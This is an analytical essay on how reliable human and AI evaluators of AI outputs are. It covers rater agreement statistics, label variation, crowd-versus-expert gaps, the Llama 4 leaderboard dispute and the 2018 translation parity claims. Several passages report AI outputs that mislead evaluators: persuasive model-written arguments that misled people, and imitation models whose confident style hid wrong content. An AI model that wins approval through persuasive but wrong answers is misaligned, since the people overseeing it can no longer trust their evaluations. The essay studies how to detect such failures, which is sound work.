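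Meta's helpfulness reward model, which was trained on these comparisons, also had trouble with close pairs. On the helpfulness test set, it predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator considered the chosen response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the annotator was unsure or saw a negligible difference. The second figure is close to chance, which suggests that many of those choices contained little information, although the model may also have failed to learn real but subtle preferences.

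Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for a newer family of models, but a recent study found the same difficulty with close comparisons. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked annotators to judge replies in everyday conversations, such as those about choosing a phone or planning a trip. In paid pilots beforehand, annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently. The researchers concluded that forcing such a choice would add noise and reduce agreement, so they asked only whether each reply was reasonable.

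That change makes the data more consistent but coarser. If nearly every reply from a good model is reasonable, the prevalence problem comes back.

### What agreement can establish

Raw agreement between two evaluators limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree about a yes-or-no item that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on 82 of 100 items and disagree on 18, they have made at least 18 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy is at most 91%. It could be as low as 9% if they were also wrong on every item they agreed on. These limits hold whether or not their errors are independent.

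Low agreement is more informative about accuracy than high agreement. If two evaluators agree on only 60% of items that have one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong on each of the remaining items, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%. This limit holds however common each answer is. It does not apply to items with more than one defensible answer, because both evaluators may be right.

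A change in agreement is harder to interpret because the outputs usually change too. Developers can check whether the outputs or the evaluation process caused the change by mixing a fixed set of older outputs into each new batch. If agreement falls on the new outputs but not on the old ones, the new outputs are probably harder to judge or closer in quality. If it falls on both, something about the evaluators or their instructions has changed.

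Kappa can double when one rater becomes much stricter than the other, even if they agree no more often. This is the second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, two raters agree on 60% of items, one says yes to 60% of all items and the other to 70%, and kappa is 0.13. In another, they also agree on 60%, but one says yes to 60% of all items and the other to only 30%, and kappa is 0.26. Reporting how often each rater says yes would reveal this difference.

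It also helps to report agreement on acceptances and rejections separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's example with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.32, both raters say yes to 80 items and no to five, and they split on the other 15. When one rater says yes, the other agrees about 91% of the time, but when one says no, the other agrees only 40% of the time. The 40% matters most to evaluators looking for rare faults. Many papers introducing datasets report kappa-type coefficients without accounting for imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise, according to a review by Klie and colleagues that James cites.

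If developers know how many outputs are faulty, they can correct kappa for prevalence. Let f be the share of outputs that are faulty and m the share that evaluators flag. For two equally skilled evaluators with independent errors:

kappa = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m(1 − m)

With f = 0.05, m = 0.14 and a kappa of 0.25, sensitivity plus specificity comes to about 1.8, or 0.9 each, which matches the evaluators' true skill. But this correction is unreliable when evaluators share errors, even if the prevalence is known. For the evaluators who judged by polish, it gives an average of sensitivity and specificity of about 0.87, when the true average is 0.30.

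Testing evaluators on outputs already known to be wrong measures their false acceptance rate and shows whether their errors are independent. If two evaluators each accept 30 of 100 such outputs and their errors are independent, about nine outputs should be accepted by both. If both accept 25 of the same ones, they are missing the same faults, and their agreement on other outputs will exaggerate their accuracy.

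The known items need to be about as hard as the outputs under review. Subasic and colleagues had annotators judge a set of replies that included random ones and reworded versions of the human-written reply. Annotators rated the reworded replies highest and the random ones lowest, which shows that they were paying attention and could recognize nonsense. This result is much weaker evidence that they could catch a subtle error in a reply that reads well.

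## Does disagreement show evaluators out of their depth or a question with no single answer?

Low agreement is evidence of mistakes only when each item has one right answer. If two people often disagree about whether the steps in a mathematical proof are valid, they are probably struggling to follow it. But if they read a joke and only one of them finds it funny, neither has made a mistake, and a third person's vote would only show whose sense of humour is more common.

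Agreement figures can be the same whether evaluators are out of their depth or the question has no single answer, but a developer should respond to the two cases differently. Evaluators who can't follow a proof need help or need to be replaced. Conflicting verdicts on whether a joke is funny are worth keeping, because they correctly record that people differ.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the name "human label variation" to disagreement on questions with no single answer. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right, and distinguishes variation from errors such as lapses of attention. But Plank also lists the annotator's uncertainty among the causes of variation. An evaluator who can't follow a proof is uncertain and may be giving their best judgment, yet their verdict can still be plainly wrong. The term is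 more useful for judging whether evaluators are reliable if it covers only disagreement between competent people about items with more than one defensible answer.

James points out that low agreement can also result from vague instructions or too little evaluator training, which a developer can often fix.

### Evidence that some disagreement is stable

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, where people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected about 50 ratings for each of 500 sentence pairs. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

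If the raters differed only through random error, their ratings for each pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer, with a wider curve for harder pairs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by fitting both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to some of the ratings, then checking which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs needed only one curve, but for 20% of pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the mixture's weight. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully.

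Random error doesn't easily explain two clusters of ratings, but a common misreading could. If a third of raters overlooked the word "not", their ratings would cluster around the wrong answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who left out a set of puns because some people "just don't appreciate puns," looked at examples and judged the disagreements legitimate. That is reasonable for short everyday sentences and raters from English-speaking countries, but it would be much riskier to assume about proofs.

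Asking evaluators for their reasons reveals more than their ratings do. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) had annotators explain each label as they chose it, and found that they often disagreed because they were answering different implicit questions about the same sentences. Rewording the task might remove some of that disagreement. In about 13% of cases, annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently, so agreement can also hide differences in interpretation. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who used the same kind of reasoning were very likely to choose the same label.

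### Asking annotators to review their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to separate errors from label variation. They chose 500 sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators independently gave each pair one or more of the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither", and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose.

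At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator had called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected that explanation. It was wrong because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so a majority vote among them would have missed the error.

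| Labels kept | Distinct labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose authors still accepted their explanations | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels whose explanations most other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Errors therefore explained part of the disagreement, but many pairs kept more than one label. The rise to 0.69 is partly a result of the method, because discarding labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence because annotators withdrew only their own labels, though they had just read everyone else's explanations and may have been influenced by them.

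This procedure catches mistakes that people recognize when they look again, but an evaluator who can't follow a proof may endorse the same bad argument twice. Other people's verdicts can help, but any disagreement with them also has to be explained. Of the 153 explanations for "neither" that were ruled out on review, 92 failed only because most of the other annotators rejected them. Those 92 could be errors that the people who wrote them didn't notice, or defensible readings that the others didn't share.

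### Five tests on one set of items

Suppose twelve evaluators judge 40 proof steps, half of them valid, and 40 jokes, half of them puns. Each evaluator judges 80% of the proof steps correctly and makes errors at random. Six of the evaluators like puns and six don't, but all twelve have the same taste in other jokes. They record their reaction to a joke correctly 95% of the time. Two evaluators chosen at random would agree on about 68% of the proof steps and 68% of the jokes.

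The table shows what five further tests would find under the following assumptions. Accuracy on the proof steps rises to 90% with extra time, and to 95% either when mathematicians take over or when the original evaluators read one another's reasons. Nobody's taste in jokes changes, and professional comedy writers are just as divided about puns.

| Test | Proof steps | Jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same evaluator again: agreement with own earlier verdict | 68% | 90% |
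| Allow more time: agreement between evaluators | 82% | 68% |
| Add expertise: agreement between evaluators | 90% | 68% |
| Show reasons and allow revision: agreement between evaluators | 90% | 68% |
| Look for groups: agreement within and across groups | 68%, 68% | 90%, 50% |

Having the same people judge the same item twice can help explain disagreement, because random errors don't repeat reliably. If people agree with themselves no more often than with one another, stable differences in taste can't explain why they disagree. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) recommends this check and finds that language-processing studies rarely report it. But a stable verdict can still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who lacks medical knowledge and twice labels the same true claim about vitamin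 D false. A competent evaluator's opinion can also change. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) notes that people's judgments are rarely consistent over time, and that labels for hate speech depend on emotional and moral reactions.

More time should help evaluators who know enough to check a proof but have been rushing. If more time makes no difference, the question may have no single answer, or the evaluators may know too little for time to help. The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues missed many errors even without a tight time limit.

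Giving people more to read can increase disagreement. In another experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked for the same kind of judgment about single words, then sentences, then a full paragraph and a sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They suggest that people interpret isolated words in a standard way, while a paragraph leaves more room for different interpretations. Longer texts also require more concentration, so some of the increase may come from rating errors.

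Bringing in experts is a stronger test, since mathematicians should agree on the proof steps even if the original evaluators never would. Disagreement that remains among experts is more likely to be legitimate, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats it as something to study rather than a fault in the data. Agreement among experts is harder to interpret on matters of taste. Comedy writers who had all learned to despise puns would agree more than the original twelve evaluators, but their agreement would reflect a learned preference and wouldn't be evidence that puns aren't funny.

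Showing evaluators each other's reasons also affects the two kinds of item differently. A counterexample can convince someone that a proof step is invalid, but people may understand why somebody else laughed at a joke and still not find it funny. Developers should therefore ask evaluators whether they would change their own verdict and whether the other person's reason makes sense. If most people keep their verdicts but accept one another's reasons, label variation is the more likely explanation. The reasons should come from people or be easy to check, because persuasive arguments written by a model misled evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

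Groups of evaluators who agree with one another are the easiest pattern to overinterpret. The evaluators who like puns agree with one another 90% of the time and with the rest half the time, while any two evaluators agree equally often on the proof steps. But if six of the twelve had studied mathematics, the proof verdicts could split into groups too. Chew and colleagues warn that such groups can reflect differences in expertise, or a shortcut or set of guidelines that some annotators share.

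Neither asking again nor looking for groups exposes a misconception that everyone shares. That takes added expertise or reasons that evaluators can check.

### What Dawid and Skene's model assumes

Developers often need one label per item, so they combine the verdicts statistically. The standard approach builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. A common way to fit the model starts with the majority verdict on each item and scores every annotator against those verdicts. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

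The model suits the proof steps and needs no gold labels. It assumes that every item has one true label and that evaluators' errors are independent once that label is fixed. If those assumptions hold and some evaluators are better than others, the model can identify the better ones and give their labels more weight.

The jokes violate both assumptions. Suppose only four of the twelve evaluators like puns. The majority will rate every pun "not funny", so these four will match the majority on almost none of the puns. They will still match it on nearly all the other jokes, for about 50% agreement overall. A simple version of the model that gives each evaluator a single accuracy score would treat their verdicts as random and ignore them. Yet the four agree with one another about 90% of the time, far more often than they would by chance. Checking whether low-scoring evaluators agree with one another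 would reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen with proofs. If eight evaluators share a misconception and four do not, the model may give the lowest scores to the four who are right.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, used a simulation to measure the loss of minority views. They created 150 annotators, roughly 80% in one group and 20% in another, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. The groups held different true opinions on some items. As the share of such items increased, Dawid and Skene's model and four other methods still recovered the majority's opinions but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's.

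Ivey and colleagues' own model, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group and recovered most of both groups' true labels in simulation. The simulated annotators followed the rule that NUTMEG assumes, which gave it an advantage. NUTMEG is also the wrong tool for proofs, because it would treat the shared mistakes of a group of confused beginners as correct for that group. The developer has to decide whether a question has one answer before choosing a model, because neither model can determine that.

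When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels in their review by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the first 100 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. This suggests that a rare label is worth checking, but for most of those 100, at least one annotator who had chosen the label still stood by their explanation.

### When a task is both hard and contested

Many judgments of AI outputs require both knowledge and taste. To decide whether a chatbot's explanation of a proof suits a beginner, an evaluator has to follow the proof and also decide how much detail a beginner needs. Suppose six of twelve evaluators want more detail than the others, and the two standards lead to different verdicts on half of the explanations. If everyone applies their own standard correctly 80% of the time, two evaluators will agree about 58% of the time on average. Training that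 raises accuracy to 95% would raise agreement to about 68%, but more training could add only a few points because the two groups would still want different amounts of detail.

The disagreement that training removes comes mostly from the task's difficulty, while the rest is mostly due to evaluators having different standards. A developer who expected 90% agreement might conclude that the training had failed, and one who dismissed the task as subjective after seeing the original 58% would have missed errors that training could remove.

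In real annotation projects, disagreement can come both from evaluators' lack of expertise and from questions with no single answer. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. According to the paper, earlier work found the lowest agreement on attitudes that a text implies but doesn't state. Recognizing these attitudes takes training in a specialized theory, but it also depends on the reader and the context.

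Chew and colleagues tried to measure the mixture by reanalysing the reviews in *VariErr NLI*. They modelled the chance that one annotator would accept another's explanation and estimated how much each source contributed to the variance. Differences between reviewers in how readily they accepted explanations contributed 1.16, differences between items 0.94, and the tendency of particular pairs of annotators to accept each other's reasoning 0.23. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several individual truths than a single shared one. That conclusion seems too strong, given that there were only four annotators and the items contributed so much of the variance. A reviewer who accepts more explanations may be less careful, not just more open to other readings.

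*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with one human annotator at a time, after sorting the texts by whether two other people agreed. The models matched that annotator much less often on texts the other two had disagreed about, and the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. Texts that are simply hard could produce the same pattern, so the comparison is more useful for finding troublesome texts than for explaining why people disagree about them.

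*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) tries to separate the ambiguity of a task from the failings of the model doing it. Its estimates of ambiguity stayed stable across models and prompts on four tasks. One would expect this if the ambiguity belonged to the task, but difficulties shared by all the models could also produce stable estimates.

### When adjudication manufactures consensus

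Teams often resolve disagreements by having annotators discuss them until they agree on one label. This can work well for a proof, because one person may point out a mistake that the others missed. But people may also defer to whoever is most senior or confident, or adopt a rule mainly because everyone can apply it.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their annotators to agree, and succeeded. But few viewers would have agreed with the result, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

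Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this pressure by hiding names and letting each annotator judge the explanations independently, without having to reach a joint verdict. Teams that hold discussions can record each person's verdict beforehand and ask again in private a few weeks later. If people return to their original verdicts, the discussion probably changed what they were willing to say more than what they thought.

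A rise in agreement about the jokes from 68% to 90% after a meeting would be suspicious, since nothing suggests that anybody's taste has changed. The same rise on the proof steps could come from better understanding or from deference to one confident person. Including a few steps whose validity is already known would help show which.

Replacing human evaluators with AI judges can create a similar false consensus. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, and warn that using them for contested questions can hide informative disagreement. A developer who switches might see agreement rise on both the jokes and the proof steps because the AI judges share one taste in jokes and make the same mistakes about proofs.

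## What does it show when crowd raters and experts disagree?

When raters in the same group disagree, their verdicts alone can't show who is right. Comparing two groups can help if we have good reason to think one judges better. Developers often rely on crowd raters because experts are expensive and scarce. When the two groups differ, the crowd may be missing something, but the experts may also be stricter or want something different.

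### Gaps that change decisions

Suppose crowd raters and experts give three systems scores out of five. This table shows the crowd's average scores and three invented sets of expert scores.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Experts who score lower | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Experts with a different ranking | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Experts with opposite preferences | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

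If experts score every system one point lower than crowd raters do, both groups still rank the systems in the same order, and the developer would choose the same one. A reward model trained on comparisons would also learn the same preferences, because a constant difference cancels out when two scores are compared. The lower scores matter only if the developer has set a pass mark.

If the crowd ranks systems differently from experts, a developer who relies on the crowd releases A when experts would choose B. Opposite preferences are worse because training on the crowd's verdicts would also push a system towards outputs like A's, which the experts like least. Collecting more of those verdicts would strengthen the effect.

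A crowd may also see no difference between systems that experts can easily rank. A developer who relies on the crowd then chooses more or less at random, even though the crowd's ratings don't contradict the experts'.

### Early comparisons

Crowd raters had trouble telling human writing from machine writing even with older models. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3. Guessing would have scored 50%. They were no less confident with GPT-3, marking about half of their verdicts "definitely" in both cases.

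The workers may have done so badly because they focused on form, such as spelling and style, where GPT-3 rarely made mistakes. In a sample of 150 of their explanations, comments about form were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Practising on three examples with the answers explained raised accuracy to 55%, but the gain was not statistically significant for any single type of text.

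This study had no expert group, and workers can fail to identify an author without misjudging quality. They would also have scored 50% if GPT-3 had written as well as people. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested judgments of quality more directly. Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rated 200 short human-written stories and 200 by GPT-2 on a five-point scale. The first figure in each cell is the average for the human stories, and the second is for GPT-2's. The ranges come from repeating the crowd's ratings of the human stories on three days.

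| | Relevance to the prompt | Coherence | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one type of story at a time | 3.46–3.71, 3.44 | 3.92–4.11, 3.82 | 3.37–3.73, 3.42 |
| Crowd, both types side by side | 3.49, 2.70 | 3.83, 3.39 | 3.48, 2.99 |
| Teachers, one type at a time | 3.82, 2.54 | 4.38, 3.73 | 3.69, 2.96 |

The teachers clearly preferred the human stories to the AI ones, while crowd workers rated the two types almost the same unless they saw them together. Both groups rated the two types about equally on grammar. Part of the crowd's problem was low effort. On average, about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds reading a story and answering four questions about it. A developer might therefore get better ratings without hiring teachers, by changing the task or removing hurried workers.

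*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that as generated text improved, some researchers gave up on crowdsourcing and turned to teachers or trained evaluators. Others compared the crowd's ratings with automatic tests. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's outputs, hoping to reproduce its abilities cheaply. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

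However, the broadly trained imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. One imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same format as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's, so using it as the judge would not have exposed the problem.

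The study by Gudibande and colleagues shows that a crowd can report near parity with ChatGPT while large differences in knowledge remain. It doesn't show how many of the crowd's 255 verdicts were wrong, because the researchers did not check them one by one, the 70% includes ties, and the automatic tests used different questions.

### When experts and readers want opposite things

More recently, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found that expert writers and general readers had opposite preferences in fiction and literary non-fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, they recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. These writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general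 readers then compared human excerpts with AI ones without knowing which were which. No writer judged their own work.

When asked which excerpt was better written, the MFA writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These percentages follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to AI, then:

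odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

The paper describes the MFA writers as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human excerpts. When judging writing quality, they actually chose the human excerpts by a little under three to one. That preference is still large, and it is the opposite of the general readers' preference.

The general readers also disagreed a lot among themselves. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers. Given how often each group chose AI, two general readers would agree on roughly 55% of pairs and two MFA writers on roughly 77%. A single general reader's verdict is therefore weak evidence, but averaging 19 readers' verdicts on each of 150 pairs removed enough noise to show a statistically clear preference for AI, which the MFA writers did not share.

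Clichés account for some of the difference. The MFA writers tended to reject excerpts that an AI-detection program scored as likely AI-written, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers were much less sensitive to the features that distinguish AI text, so a developer who trained a model on their votes would have little reason to expect fewer clichés.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

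Public voters can also reward a style that a developer has tuned a model to produce. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its head of generative AI advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released to the public. In a statement of 8 April that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena changed its policies, added the public version to its leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons.

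The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version did much worse with voters, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post of 11 April ranking it 32nd. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality".

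No expert panel judged the two versions, so we can't tell from this case how many voters chose a worse answer because they liked its style. The experimental version may have been more helpful in some conversations. But developers can't learn much from its high score about the model they could download. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public model 15th of 101 at its release on an index of benchmark results. That rank can't be compared directly with 32nd place on LMArena because the two rankings cover different sets of models.

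A leaderboard can mislead even if every voter judges well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes systematic problems with the site and suggests that some built up through design choices and concessions to large providers. In the Llama 4 dispute, the ranking depended on which version Meta chose to submit as well as on voters' preferences.

### Do experts judge better or just differently?

Disagreement between experts and the crowd is evidence against the crowd only if both are trying to judge the same thing, which is doubtful in fiction. The MFA writers had trained in similar programmes and were judging one another's work, so they may have shared a taste for the kind of prose those programmes teach. General readers are closer to the book-buying public. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages.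 A publisher who wants to know what will sell has good reason to trust the general readers, whose low agreement may reflect varied tastes more than poor judgment.

Taste is a weaker explanation for the teachers' verdicts on GPT-2's stories. Workers who saw a human story beside GPT-2's came closer to the teachers' ranking than a separate group who saw one type at a time, although nobody had taught them the teachers' standards. Because the groups were different people, this doesn't show individuals changing their minds. It does suggest that the crowd cared about coherence and relevance but couldn't judge them well without a point of comparison.

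Emotional support is harder to classify. People want different kinds of comfort, but they can also overlook a dismissive remark in a reply. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay raters scored AI support on three qualities: Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
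| Agreement between lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The figures for lay raters use a different coefficient from the others, so small differences between rows mean little. But the lay average matched the expert average much better than individual lay raters matched one another, which suggests that some of the gap was noise. More lay raters per item would reduce the noise. The remaining difference could come from taste or from something the lay raters missed.

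*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations containing a response that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw that response as validating or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. The paper suggests that the crowd workers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context. The experts' consistency makes this plausible, though people who have learned the same theory of empathy would also tend to agree with each other.

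Developers can show crowd raters the experts' reasons. If most raters change their verdict after checking those reasons, they had probably missed something they cared about.

### When experts reach their own limit

The MFA writers' preference for human prose reversed when the AI system changed. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparisons. The MFA writers then chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for fidelity to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time.

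The two groups no longer had opposite preferences. This may be because the new excerpts were better, or because they lacked the features that the MFA writers had used to recognize weak writing. The AI-detection program had identified 97% of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3% of the new ones, and clichés no longer explained a significant part of the writers' preferences. Removing clichés is an improvement in itself, but the study had no better judge than the MFA writers to determine whether the excerpts still had subtler faults.

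In medicine, a more direct way to look for the limit is to check whether experts can still improve a model's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes HealthBench, a test OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the answers. Doctors who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. Those who edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors.

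Even when a model outscores doctors, they might still catch its mistakes, such as a dangerous dose in an answer that is otherwise better than one they would have written. OpenAI also acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, which may have put them at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own, although OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

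HealthBench also shows that experts can recognize faults in answers they couldn't have improved. The best OpenAI model compared, o3, scored only 0.60 out of 1. National Law Review's *HealthBench* notes that doctors helped write the criteria, so the models still fell well short of the doctors' collective idea of a good answer. Those models are now old, and a newer one could come much closer to meeting every criterion. The test would then be of little use for finding faults that the doctors hadn't thought to include.

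Experts in AI research could still find serious faults in the work of much newer models in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

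The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Most of these reviews were more lenient than the authors', and one reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the authors, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. But they listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The authors were better at recognizing which faults ruined a paper.

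Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders were also co-authors of the study and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could check them. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

Professional credentials alone may not make someone a better judge. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The authors who graded the agents' work had spent months on the same question, and an ordinary reviewer with a few hours might have missed what they saw.

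### Why the gap can disappear

Suppose experts and crowd raters compare pairs of outputs in which one output is better, and the two groups make errors independently of each other. Both groups become less accurate as the outputs become harder to judge.

| Experts right | Crowd right | Experts and crowd disagree | Experts right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 42% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
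| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When experts are right 90% of the time, a disagreement is strong evidence that the crowd is wrong. When both groups are guessing, they disagree even more often, but their disagreements don't show who is right. Researchers who compare the groups' average preferences instead of individual verdicts won't see these disagreements, because both groups choose each system about half the time.

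The gap between crowd raters and experts disappears if the crowd learns to judge well, but it also disappears if the same persuasive errors fool both groups. A developer could tell these cases apart by consulting someone who judges better than the experts, but at some point there is no such person. Tests and planted errors can still help on tasks where somebody knows the answer independently.

### How early the gap is visible

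A developer can compare the two groups as soon as a system produces outputs, before anyone relies on them. This can be inexpensive. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 for the crowd to rate 200 stories and $187.50 for the teachers, or $262.50 for teachers hired through a freelancing site. Harder work costs much more to evaluate, and Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers partly because experts need days for each review.

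The Llama 4 discrepancy appeared only after release because the public version was not on the leaderboard at launch. Meta could have asked people to compare the two versions before release and experts to check whether the preferred answers were also more accurate.

Crowd raters usually start missing faults before experts do, so the gap between the two groups should widen as a system improves, then narrow as experts begin to miss the same faults. A developer who first compares the groups late in this process may find a small gap and conclude that the crowd is reliable. Repeating the comparison with each new version makes that mistake less likely. If the gap closes although the crowd raters have had no new training or instructions, the developer should test the experts on outputs with known errors before trusting either group.

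## Why were the 2018 claims of human parity in machine translation overturned?

In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced, based on crowd ratings, that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two other groups had rechecked the same outputs and had evidence that the human translations were better. They later combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020).

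### The claim and how Microsoft tested it

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) considered two definitions of human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Under the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. They adopted the second, a statistical definition under which a machine reaches parity on a set of texts if people's scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations.

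The sentences came from the test set for the 2017 competition run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. They saw the sentences in random order, without the rest of the article. Hassan and colleagues included deliberately damaged translations to identify careless workers. They ran the evaluation three times on one set of sentences and once on each of three others, and their main result combines the three rounds on the first set.

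| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation ordered by Microsoft | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| Human translation supplied by WMT | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

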